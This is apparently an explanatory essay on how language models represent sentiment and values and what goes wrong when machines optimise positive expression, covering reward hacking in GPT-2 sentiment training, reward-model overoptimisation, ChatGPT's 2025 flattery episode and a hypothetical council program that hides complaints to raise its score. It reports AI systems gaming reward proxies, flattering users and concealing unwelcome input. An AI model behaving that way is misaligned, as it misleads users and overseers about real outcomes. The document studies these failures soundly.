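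Another of their tests comes closer to what people care about. The model gets a short story in which John loves parties, Mark hates them, and both are invited to a grand gala. It then has to predict whether John feels "excited" or "nervous", which requires connecting John's likes to his reaction and keeping his attitude separate from Mark's. A correct prediction shows that the model can follow the characters' attitudes, but it is no evidence that the model itself values parties.

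Tigges and colleagues suspected that their direction might be a blend of several more specific ones. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) examined what a single direction leaves out. They had GPT-4o write positive and negative versions of 221 everyday events, such as a restaurant changing a reservation, in four tones and for four kinds of reader. They then fed the texts to three models and, for each pair, subtracted the model's internal numbers for the negative version from those for the positive one.

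On average, these differences pointed in almost the same direction whatever the tone or audience, with cosines of 0.95 to 0.98. For an individual pair, the shared direction accounted for only 17 to 30 per cent of the squared size of the difference. Part of the remainder varied systematically with tone or audience, so what a model stores about a text's sentiment depends partly on whether the text is formal or casual, for instance, or meant for specialists or children. Adding this part of the difference changed the tone of one model's writing while almost always keeping its sentiment the same.

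### From pleasant to right

A model that represents "pleasant" and "unpleasant" might also represent "right" and "wrong". Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, looked for this distinction in BERT, which had learned from books and the English Wikipedia. They took 54 verbs, such as "steal", "lie", "love" and "help", and put them into questions such as "Should I lie?" BERT turned each question into a list of numbers. The researchers then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, and called the result the moral direction. If u is the list of numbers for a new phrase and m is the moral direction, the phrase's score is

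score = u · m

A phrase's score is how far it lies along the direction. The researchers rescaled the scores so that "killing people", the most extreme phrase, received −1.

They compared the scores with yes-or-no answers from 29 students in Darmstadt and 234 people online in ten countries. The correlations were 0.78 and 0.79. The direction also reflected some changes of context. Given pairs of statements such as one about shooting at a paper target and one about shooting at a person, it identified the more acceptable statement 84 per cent of the time.

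Nobody trained BERT on these judgements, but the result depended partly on the researchers' choice of verbs. They had selected positive, negative and neutral verbs based on earlier findings. Randomly chosen verbs produced a direction that correlated only moderately with people's answers, or not at all.

For some phrases, the direction's score differs from people's judgements. In the last two columns, 1 means everyone answered yes and −1 means everyone answered no.

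| Phrase | BERT | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Helping a thief | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Having a gun to defend myself | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 |

BERT scored killing time above helping old people, which neither group did. Its score for eating meat differed from both groups' scores, but the groups' scores also differed from each other, so no single score could have matched both.

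A direction for pleasantness would rank the 54 verbs in much the same order. The highest-scoring verbs included "congratulate", "compliment", "welcome" and "smile", and the lowest included "kill", "murder" and "slaughter". Smiling is friendly, but few people think it is among the best things a person can do. Pleasant acts are often permissible and unpleasant ones often wrong, so a direction for pleasantness could correlate well with moral judgement but fail whenever pleasantness and morality diverge, as when someone has to report a friend's crime.

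The direction is useful in practice even if this is what it measures. Schramowski and colleagues used it to filter the words GPT-2 could choose while writing. The share of test prompts that led to at least one highly toxic continuation fell from 9.8 to 1.2 per cent. Toxic language is usually unpleasant, so a filter can catch it without a deep account of morality. The researchers warn against using the scores as moral advice.

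### Ranking lives by pleasantness

In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) presented ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples covering several moral theories. For utilitarianism, the theory that well-being is the only thing that matters in itself, they made pleasantness the explicit target, on the grounds that pleasure and pain strongly affect well-being.

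Workers wrote pairs of scenarios and ranked them by how pleasant they would be for a typical person from the United States. In one pair, a mother insists on receiving a text message during her child's first date, which ranks above her insisting on coming along. Other workers ranked the pairs again, and the researchers discarded pairs that caused substantial disagreement.

A model then learned to give each scenario s a number U(s), called its utility. Training adjusted the numbers so that the following formula gave a high probability to the workers' rankings:

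P(s₁ is more pleasant than s₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(U(s₁) − U(s₂)))

The table shows how often the models ranked a pair correctly. Guessing would be right half the time. The hard test has fewer superficial clues, such as words that tend to appear in the more pleasant scenario.

| Method | Ordinary test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging word embeddings | 67.9% | 42.6% |
| GPT-3, with a few examples | 73.7% | 64.8% |
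| BERT-large, trained on the task | 74.6% | 49.1% |
| RoBERTa-large, trained on the task | 79.5% | 62.9% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge, trained on the task | 81.9% | 67.4% |

Averaging word embeddings ignores word order, yet it gave the correct answer about two-thirds of the time on the ordinary test. Vocabulary alone is therefore enough to answer much of that test.

RoBERTa-large's utilities also show how learning from comparisons of wording can go wrong. The model gave "My cup is half full" a utility of 0.2 and "My cup is half empty" −1.7. By the formula, this implies an 87 per cent probability that people would find the first more pleasant, although the cup contains the same amount. The model also gave a higher utility to winning $100,000 than to winning $101,000, and to "Everyone on Earth died" than to "I got into a severe car accident". Current models would presumably make fewer such mistakes,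 but a model that predicted these labels accurately would still only be predicting what a typical American finds pleasant.

Other researchers later tested whether this ranking was present in models not trained on the task. They used text-embedding-ada-002, an OpenAI model that turns whole passages into lists of numbers. They gave it the two scenarios in each pair together, in both orders, subtracted one list of numbers from the other, and kept only the direction along which the differences varied most. They used the workers' rankings only to determine which end of that direction was pleasant. In the best setup, this single direction ranked 73.7 per cent of the ordinary test pairs correctly, almost as many as BERT-large after training on thousands of labelled pairs.

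The result is good evidence that pleasantness is prominent in what models learn from ordinary text, but much weaker evidence for the researchers' claim that models represent human well-being. Some of their templates named the quality they were looking for, for example by stating that one scenario "is more pleasant than" the other. When they gave the model one scenario at a time, the best accuracy was 68.4 per cent, barely above the 67.9 per cent for averaging word embeddings.

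Pleasantness and well-being can also differ. A nurse who misses the last bus to sit with a dying patient has a less pleasant night than a colleague who goes home, but she may still think it was one of the most worthwhile nights of her year. To get a perfect score on the task, a model would have to rank her night below her colleague's.

Asking people directly for moral judgements avoids this confusion. Delphi, a system from the Allen Institute for AI described in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, learned from about 1.7 million such judgements of everyday situations. A user could describe an action and receive an answer such as "It's rude" or "It's okay". Delphi's training data recorded what people had called wrong, so it did not have to infer wrongness from unpleasant associations.

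In a 2022 critique, Zeerak Talat and others objected to merging many people's explicit judgements into a single answer and presenting it as a moral verdict. The training data record what people called rude, but the answer "It's rude" is a judgement of the act itself, which crosses Hume's gap between what is and what ought to be. Delphi's developers have described its purpose as modelling people's moral judgements rather than settling moral questions, but a user who reads "It's wrong" may not notice the difference.

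### Preferences nobody chose

Recent models can answer questions about what they would choose, so researchers can study their answers without looking inside them. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models many pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and made them choose one from each pair. The researchers repeated the questions with the options in both orders. They then fitted each outcome x with an average utility μₓ and a variance σₓ², so that

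P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts its input into a probability using the bell curve. If the average utilities differ by 1 and both variances are 1, for example, the model should choose the better outcome about 76 per cent of the time.

Larger models' choices fitted this formula better. They also contained fewer cycles, such as choosing a parrot over a cat, a cat over a dog and a dog over a parrot. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled sets of three options formed a cycle. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that these models have developed value systems that nobody designed. Larger models also had more similar utilities, and the researchers suggest this is because the models' training text overlapped.

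Some of the utilities are disturbing. From GPT-4o's choices, Mazeika and colleagues calculated that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They fitted a curve to its utilities for N lives in each country:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

Here a is how strongly the utility responds to the number of lives, and b differs between countries. If two countries have the same a, their exchange rate is e raised to the power of (difference in b)/a. If the difference in b is 0.7, the rate is about 2 to 1 when a = 1 and about 10 to 1 when a = 0.3. A large exchange rate can therefore come from a modest preference between countries and a weak response to numbers, like the one that led RoBERTa-large to rank a car accident below the death of everyone on Earth. An unequal rate is a serious flaw in either case, but its size alone doesn't show how strongly a model favors one nationality.

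The consistency of the choices is also weaker evidence of values than it may seem. Suppose someone used VADER, the sentiment program described earlier, to pick whichever outcome had the more positive description. The choices would never form a cycle, because each description has a fixed score. They would fit a utility function perfectly, even though the person would end up choosing "a great famine" over "a famine".

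Mazeika and colleagues have evidence beyond consistency. The larger the model, the closer its utility for a gamble was to the average utility of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. VADER could not do this calculation. When they asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. This suggests that the utilities carry over to other ways of asking, though far from completely.

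Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, question whether survey answers reveal lasting properties of a model. Some researchers give models questionnaires to find out which culture's values the models share. This method assumes that the answers do not depend on the questionnaire's design, that agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others, and that a prompt can reliably make a model represent a particular culture. Khan and colleagues tested these assumptions and concluded that the surveys have significant limitations and need systematic checks.

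*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the forced choices with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, on religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting, but the paper also reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that the deployment context changed how models ranked countries.

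These results are compatible, because a ranking can be consistent within each context and still change between contexts. Suppose a model working for a transport planner ranks cheap fares first, then night buses, then new shelters, while the same model working for a hospital ranks night buses first, then shelters, then fares. Neither ranking contains a cycle, so a utility function could fit each perfectly. A researcher who tested only one context would find coherent preferences but could not conclude that the model has them in general.

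*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that, across 106 models, a model's answers swung when the same question was repeated. The paper therefore describes a model's values as a distribution rather than a fixed point. But the answers converged on what it calls a concentrated, idealised core. People's values are much more varied, so even a stable core would poorly summarise the values of the people whose writing the models learned from. The core may owe as much to the later training that companies use to make models helpful and polite as to that writing.

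### Telling a value from a prejudice

According to Mazeika and colleagues, GPT-4o may deny favouring one country's people when asked directly, even though its choices imply that it does. They treat the choices as better evidence of its values. One could also take the denial as expressing its values and the choices as a prejudice left over from training, just as a person can sincerely believe in equality and still react differently to different names. A utility function fits the choices equally well on either interpretation.

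The same problem arises when researchers try to remove prejudice from a model. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) describes an embedding in which "man" is to "computer programmer" as "woman" is to "homemaker". An earlier team had developed a way to remove such problematic relationships while keeping unproblematic ones, presumably including that "man" is to "king" as "woman" is to "queen". Both relationships come from the same arithmetic on the same text, so someone has to judge which relationships are problematic.

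*What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) presents a program that searches for biases without being given a list of them. This is useful because, as the paper points out, an expert in the United States might never think to test for prejudice against certain Indian surnames. But the program only finds associations, so the researchers still asked people whether these matched human stereotypes.

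An association can also come from a factual belief. In *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Analysis of Values, Agendas, and Observations*, Friedman, Benkler and colleagues (2024) analysed interviews about why mothers in India might feed newborns colostrum, the thick first breast milk, or cow's milk instead. Texts favouring cow's milk described colostrum as dirty and said it might cause fever or vomiting, so an embedding trained on them would probably place "colostrum" near unpleasant words. Yet both sides were apparently concerned about the baby's health and disagreed about what colostrum does. Friedman and colleagues could see this because they had trained their program on human examples that separated claims about the world from evaluations and from statements about what people should do. Even so, they warn against attributing the values it extracts to a text's author.

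The table lists several associations that an embedding could contain, with a possible source for each.

| Association | Possible source |
|---|---|
| "Rose" with pleasant words | Many people like roses |
| African American names with unpleasant words | Racial prejudice |
| "Colostrum" with "dirty" | A belief about health |
| "Thanksgiving" with "happy" | A customary greeting |
| "Night bus" with "cancelled" | People write about the bus when it fails to come |

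These associations would all appear as cosines, and a larger cosine would not mean that an association was more worthy of respect. Collecting more text would make each measurement more precise but would not help identify the association's source.

One reply is that modern models learn from arguments as well as associations. People write a great deal about why racism is wrong, but almost nothing against harmless preferences such as liking roses. A current model can therefore usually identify a prejudice when asked. This is an advance on word embeddings, and it makes models useful for finding associations that many people would reject.

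A language model learns which attitudes writers criticise, so what it learns depends on who wrote its training text. Huckleberry Finn grew up among people who accepted slavery and despised abolitionists. A model trained only on what his neighbours wrote would associate helping Jim escape slavery with theft, and if asked to list the town's prejudices, it might well include sympathy for runaways.

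## What happens when a machine is told to maximise positive expression

An unreliable measure of values does limited harm when people only read it. A transport planner who doubts a score can ring a few residents to check it. The measure becomes more dangerous when a machine acts to raise the score, because the machine's actions can create situations in which the score is wrong.

### Machines that love smiling people

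Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison proposed an early goal of this kind in *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), a column for the journal *Computer Graphics*. He wanted intelligent machines to have unconditional love for all humans as their basic emotion. To achieve this, engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then build what these machines learned into more complex machines as innate values, so that human happiness would reinforce a machine's behaviour and unhappiness would discourage it.

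Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, objected on a mailing list in May 2003 that a drug that made everyone euphoric would satisfy the goal, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". Hibbard (2003) quotes the objection in his reply. Early tests would give no warning, because the design would seem to work until the machine had the power to replace people with mannequins. Yudkowsky later asked whether such a machine would cover the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces.

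Hibbard (2006) answered that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, machines will recognise human expressions more accurately than people do, so tiny pictures would certainly not fool them. Yudkowsky replied that one can always appeal to an unspecified better algorithm, and that Hibbard should publish his if he had one.

Hibbard was probably right about the pictures, since current image models can easily distinguish a drawing of a smile from a person. But researchers measure a recogniser's accuracy on faces that people actually have, and a powerful machine could make things that no camera has ever recorded. Suppose that a recogniser wrongly classifies one object in a million as a happy human. That error rate is excellent for describing a crowd, but a machine that could design a billion objects and build the one that scored highest would have about a thousand errors to choose from.

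Hibbard's answer also fails to rule out the drug. People who have taken it have human faces, they are smiling, and they may feel as happy as they look, so a perfect recogniser would correctly give them a high score. Anyone who objects to drugging the whole population must think that people want something besides happiness, and recognising happiness more accurately cannot add that to the measure.

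### Raising the score without the bus

The same problem can arise with much weaker machines. Suppose a council collects 100 posts a month about local transport. Sixty are complaints such as "I'm furious that they cut the night bus again", which score −0.7 each, and 40 are contented posts, which score 0.5 each. The average is (60 × −0.7 + 40 × 0.5)/100, or −0.22. The council then tells a program to raise the average, and gives it some control over the council's transport budget and online forum.

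| Action | Posts on the forum | Average score | Can residents get home? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 60 complaints, 40 contented | −0.22 | No |
| Restore the bus | 20 complaints, 80 contented | 0.26 | Yes |
| Hide the complaints | 40 contented | 0.50 | No |
| Hide the complaints and offer a prize for the happiest post | 40 delighted, at 0.9 each | 0.90 | No |

Silencing the complaints raises the score more than restoring the bus does and costs almost nothing, so the program can choose it without any hostility towards the residents.

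The score may have been a good guide to satisfaction for years before a program was told to maximise it. Nobody was hiding negative posts, so the average rose mostly when the service improved. That record is weak evidence of what will happen once a program compares every available action by its effect on the average. The program will favour whichever actions raise the score most easily, including some that nobody had a reason to take while the score was only a description.

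The economist Charles Goodhart noticed a similar pattern in monetary policy. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* quotes his 1984 statement that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". People now usually shorten this to the rule that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

The council could forbid the program to hide posts. The program might then get the highest score by making the complaint form twelve pages long, or by sending automatic replies that suggest friendlier wording. Each rule blocks one way of raising the score that helps no one, but the council has to think of that way first.

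### Training a language model on sentiment

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained language models to write positively, in an experiment that shows what such pressure does to text. They worked at OpenAI and used versions of GPT-2, one of the company's early models. The training had three parts:

1. The model received a short excerpt from a novel and wrote the next 24 tokens (words or pieces of words).
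2. A classifier that had learned from Amazon reviews scored the result. The reward was the logarithm of the odds that the text was positive, so 0 meant even odds and 8 meant odds of about 3,000 to 1.
3. A learning algorithm adjusted the model so that high-scoring continuations became more likely.

The researchers expected that this reward alone would lead to incoherent text, so they added a penalty for drifting away from the original model. The full reward was

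R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

where x is the excerpt, y is the continuation and r is the sentiment reward. The original model gives the continuation a probability of ρ(y|x), the model in training gives it π(y|x), and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that training has made a gushing continuation 20 times as likely as it was. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so with β = 0.5 the continuation loses 1.5 points.

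The formula also determines the best possible result of training, an ideal model that gives each continuation a probability proportional to ρ(y|x) × e^(r/β). For example, suppose an excerpt has only two possible continuations, a sober one with a reward of 0 and a gushing one with a reward of 2, and the original model writes the gushing one 1 per cent of the time. The ideal model writes the gushing one 7 per cent of the time with β = 1, and 97 per cent of the time with β = 0.25.

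When Ziegler and colleagues removed the penalty, the model wrote gibberish such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" It added the same words to a quarrel, a passage about love and a question about an aircraft that had exploded. The classifier rated this text 99.97 per cent positive on average. It had learned from reviews written by people, in which words like "easily" and "instantly" probably often praised a product, and nothing in them had taught it to mark down nonsense.

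The penalty made the text readable, but the classifier was still a poor judge of happy fiction. The researchers also trained a model on human choices. Workers saw four continuations of an excerpt and picked the most positive and happy one, taking into account the characters' moods, the narrator's mood and the events. A reward model, a program that scores outputs, then learned to predict their picks. People preferred the writing of the model trained on only 5,000 picks to that of the classifier-trained model in 77 per cent of contexts. Even this simple instruction left much to individual judgement, as two workers chose the same continuation only 38 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. Two of the researchers agreed 62 per cent of the time.

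During one training run, a change to the code accidentally flipped the sign of the reward, so training favoured whatever people rated lowest. This would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug flipped the sign of the penalty too, and the model went on writing natural English. Workers had been instructed to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the excerpt. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished. They suggested that any worker should be able to halt training, as workers on a Toyota assembly line can stop the line by pulling a cord.

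The accident shows that the drift penalty keeps text fluent but does not stop the reward from making it bad.

### The wedding parties

In a better-known case, a model stayed fluent but still went wrong. According to *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on an online AI forum, Paul Christiano told the post's author that he and his colleagues at OpenAI had once accidentally trained a model too hard on a positive-sentiment reward. Whatever opening they gave it, the story ended up at a wedding party. The model usually found a reasonable way to get there, but at least once it ended the story with a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding.

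This evidence is anecdotal. Christiano was a researcher on the 2019 experiments, so he was well placed to know, but the post retells his account from memory ("something like this") and includes no samples of the model's writing. He said they had tested only openings from fiction and that, as far as he knew, OpenAI did not investigate further.

The account is plausible, though. A weak sentiment classifier may assign a higher probability of being positive to a wedding than to a quiet reconciliation or a good night's sleep. If so, a wedding is the highest-scoring ending for any story, even if readers would enjoy the other endings more.

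The reward also scored each text separately, so it could not account for repetition. A reader might be glad of a wedding at the end of one story but tired of weddings by the tenth. A model that answered residents' letters would have the same flaw. A reply to the night-bus complaint that congratulated the resident on their healthy walk home might score well each time, even if the council sent it to everyone.

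### How true quality rises and then falls

Nobody measured how much worse the wedding stories became as training continued. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) designed an experiment that could measure such a decline. Having people rate the text at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model instead and treated its score, the "gold" score, as true quality. They then trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on the large model's choices between pairs of answers.

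The researchers pushed a language model towards high proxy scores in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, as in the sentiment experiments. The other was best-of-n sampling, a simpler method in which the model writes n answers and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. A larger n means stronger optimisation for the proxy score.

They measured how far each method had moved the model's output from where it started. Their distance, d, is the square root of the average log ratio in Ziegler and colleagues' penalty. For best-of-n, d² = log n − (n − 1)/n. The gold score then followed these curves:

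- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how quickly quality improves at first, and β (not the penalty's β) reflects how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. For best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α/(2β). The table shows the curve for illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance (d) | True quality |
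|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Choosing from 60,000 answers therefore gives a worse result than choosing from 10, although the chosen answer has a higher proxy score. Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to 60,000, so the formula is more convincing than a curve fitted after seeing all the results.

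Ordinary random error cannot explain the fall. Suppose that the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and that both follow bell curves centred on zero. The expected true score of an answer is then

proxy score × Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, a proxy score of 4 corresponds to an expected true score of 2, and a proxy score of 6 corresponds to an expected true score of 3. The expected true score is lower than the proxy score but still rises with it. Quality can fall only if the errors behave differently, for example if they grow larger in the strange outputs that only an extensive search finds, as the classifier's errors did with gibberish.

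Larger proxies and more training data both improved gold scores, but the drift penalty did not. At any given distance from the original model, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

The experiment was in some ways easier than real conditions. The gold model always gave consistent answers, unlike the workers who chose happy continuations. The proxies also learned from labels for the same quality that the experiment treated as the truth, so more labels could bring a proxy closer to its target. A billion more labels would make a sentiment classifier better at judging tone, but not at telling whether a forum is cheerful because the bus came back or because the complaints have gone.

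Later work found the same pattern in some newer methods that skip the reward model and train a language model directly on people's choices. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve found for reinforcement learning also fits these methods well, using GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for answer length, one of the simple features that such models exploit, did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

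Both curves rise before they fall, so a little optimisation of an imperfect proxy can be worthwhile, but it is difficult to know when to stop. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that earlier studies often took the proxy as given, without examining how far a given set of preference data allows a model to move. A council optimising a sentiment score would need to know this. It could find the peak only by measuring what residents want in some other way, because the sentiment score keeps rising after that point.

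### When a goal leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that this kind of decline is unavoidable under certain conditions. In their model, people care about several features of the world, but the machine's goal includes only some of them. Because resources are limited, improving one feature eventually means giving up some of another.

A council's budget provides a small example. Residents care about having a pleasant online forum and about getting home at night. The council has £100,000 to divide between moderators for the forum and night buses, and each doubling of spending on either adds one point to the value that residents get:

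value = log₂(forum spending) + log₂(bus spending)

with spending in thousands of pounds. The machine's goal contains only the first term, because the council can measure the tone of the forum but has no measure of who is stranded.

| Forum | Night buses | Machine's score | Value to residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | £90,000 | 3.3 | 9.8 |
| £50,000 | £50,000 | 5.6 | 11.3 |
| £90,000 | £10,000 | 6.5 | 9.8 |
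| £99,000 | £1,000 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| £99,990 | £10 | 6.6 | 0.0 |

At first the machine helps the residents, because the forum was short of money. After the halfway point, each further gain harms them more than it helps. The move from the fourth row to the fifth raises the machine's score by about 0.01 and lowers the value to residents by 6.6.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the machine's optimisation settles at a final state, every feature the goal omits will be at its lowest possible level. The proof is that if any money remained for buses, the machine could raise its score by moving some of it to the forum, so it could not yet have finished.

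The result may still be tolerable if the lowest possible level is high enough. Suppose a law requires the council to spend at least £20,000 on night buses. The machine then stops at £80,000 and £20,000, where the value to residents is 10.6, up from 9.8 at the start.

The second theorem gives the exact condition under which every incomplete goal is dangerous. Consider the set of possible states worth at least a given amount to people. If this set is closed and bounded for every amount, then any goal that omits a feature can leave people arbitrarily badly off, provided that the feature can fall far enough. If this condition fails, some incomplete goals are safe. In the budget example, the condition holds because extra spending on the forum brings diminishing benefits, which cannot make up for an endless loss of buses. It would not hold if every point lost on buses added a full point on the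 forum, since the residents' total would then never fall.

Under the theorem, some actions can still improve both features. Restoring the bus may cheer up the forum too, and a machine might well begin with that. The theorem is about what happens when the machine keeps optimising after these easy gains run out. It does not establish how soon this happens, so a weak program with little control over the budget might never get that far.

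### Thumbs up

A similar problem appeared in ChatGPT in April 2025, after OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the chatbot's main model. Users soon complained that ChatGPT flattered them and praised plainly bad ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it.

In an explanation published in early May, OpenAI said that the update had included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It believed that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check, and noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. The usual tests had looked good, as had a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. None of the tests it used to decide on the release specifically measured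 flattery.

OpenAI changed several things at once, so its account does not show how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-up is also better evidence of approval than a sentiment score, because the user gives it deliberately and about a specific answer. But it records the user's reaction on reading the answer, before they have had a chance to act on it. Suppose the night-bus resident asks a chatbot to check a furious letter that blames a driver by name. An answer that calls the letter brave and powerful may well earn a thumbs-up. A more useful answer would point out that the council, not the driver, cut the route, but the resident might not appreciate this until the next day.

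Ziegler and colleagues had run into a related problem in 2019, when they trained a model to summarise Reddit posts. Workers preferred its summaries to ones written by people 96 per cent of the time, which the researchers called worrisome. The model copied whole sentences from the posts 71 per cent of the time. The researchers suspected that workers short of time were checking mainly for copying, because copied sentences make it easy to confirm that a summary is accurate. The ratings measured something other than the quality the researchers wanted, even though they came from real people.

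### Ranking by engagement and ranking by values

Social media companies have optimised another kind of expression for much longer. Their programs order each user's feed mainly by predicted engagement, such as clicks, likes, shares and replies. A furious reply counts as engagement just as a delighted one does, so maximising engagement can spread anger, whereas maximising thumbs-ups would spread flattery.

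In 2025, Smitha Milli and colleagues published an audit of Twitter's ranking program. They compared the tweets it selected for users with the most recent tweets from the accounts those users followed, and asked the users about both. The program selected more tweets that expressed anger or hostility towards political opponents, and users felt worse about the other side after reading them. Users did not prefer the political tweets that the program chose. When the researchers ranked tweets by what users said they wanted to see, angry and hostile tweets became less common, but the new ranking also tended to favour the user's own political side.

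Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their theorem with a content feed. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content variety and community well-being, but they include only the first two in the program's goal, because variety is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The total value to the designers rises for a while, then falls below its starting level. In the paper's simulation, this happened whichever two features the designers chose.

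*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) offers a more direct response by letting people choose the values that order their feeds. A language model labels how strongly each post expresses each of Schwartz's 19 values. The user sets weights to amplify some values and dampen others, and the program combines these weights with the labels to rank the posts.

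The researchers tested this on people's own Twitter feeds in two experiments, with 141 and 250 participants. In the first, the weights came from a values questionnaire. In the second, participants set the weights themselves and watched the feed change. Each person then saw the new feed and the engagement-based one without being told which was which. Participants could recognise the one that reflected their values, though this became harder as they adjusted more values at once. Across 188 re-ranked feeds, the correlation between the two orderings averaged 0.06, so the engagement-based order was almost unrelated to the order that people's chosen values produced.

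This improves on maximising a single positive score. Someone who amplifies caring and dampens power has stated a trade-off that their clicks could not reveal. They can also change the weights when they dislike the result. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, in theory, a person who keeps revising the machine's goal in this way can avoid the losses that a fixed goal would bring.

But the ranking is based on the values that posts express, and readers often disagree about what those are. A post that expresses caring may come from someone who cares, or from a company that has learned that caring words rise to the top of the feed. The experiments could not detect whether people would write to suit the ranking, because they re-ranked posts whose authors did not know about it. Authors would have more reason to do this as more people used the ranking.

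The recognition test also shows only that the program carried out the user's settings, a basic requirement for a value-based feed. It doesn't show whether people would still endorse the feed after living with it for a year. A person can recognise their own settings in a feed that makes them miserable. For example, a resident who sets the feed to amplify security because they dislike walking home in the dark might get a feed full of posts about burglaries.

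Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that a platform or a government could use their method to force values on people. Some of Schwartz's values, such as conformity, would suit that purpose well. Conformity includes not upsetting others, so a town council that amplified it in everyone's feed would push "I'm furious that they cut the night bus again" to the bottom. No moderator would have to delete the post, and the council could truthfully say it had ranked the feed by a basic human value.

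## What must be added before text can tell us what people want

To infer what people want from what they write, a reader has to know how those wants turn into words. A sincere resident and a hired press officer can write the same complaint about the night bus. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a program cannot work out both what writers want and how sincerely they write from observation alone, however much text it has.

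### The same sentence from opposite wants

The proof concerns behaviour in general, and writing is one kind of behaviour. It describes a person with three mathematical objects:

- The policy, π, is what the person would do in every situation. For a writer, this includes everything they would ever post or say.
- The reward function, R, is what the person wants, expressed as a number for each action in each situation.
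- The planner, p, turns wants into behaviour. It contains the person's reasoning, mistakes and biases, and for a writer also their sincerity.

A planner and a reward function explain the behaviour if p(R) = π. The observer sees only π and has to find the other two. Here are three pairs that explain "I'm furious that they cut the night bus again":

| What the resident wants | How the resident writes |
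|---|---|
| The bus back | Says what they want |
| The bus gone for good | Says the opposite of what they want |
| Nothing in particular | Writes this sentence whatever they want |

More posts would not help, because either explanation can be made to fit them. If the resident later thanks the council for restoring the bus, the second explanation implies that they are sorry to have it back.

Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by choosing the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and reason as follows:

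1. Anyone with a planner and a reward function that fit can calculate the behaviour from them. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself.
2. The third explanation in the table is that description plus an instruction to ignore wants, so it is about as short as an explanation can be. So is the claim that people want exactly what they do and never make a mistake.
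3. The second explanation is the first with two minus signs added, one to the wants and one to the planner. It is almost exactly as short, so simplicity cannot distinguish a person's wants from their opposites.
4. A realistic explanation needs extra details, such as how far each bias distorts each decision. It is probably longer than the explanations in step 2.

The first three steps hold for any reasonable programming language. The fourth is a conjecture supported by informal arguments. One of these is that people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple rule that separates what someone wants from the mistakes they make in pursuing it.

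A machine cannot avoid the problem by acting cautiously either. Whatever it does, there is some reward function that fits the behaviour and under which its choice is at least half as bad as the worst mistake it could have made.

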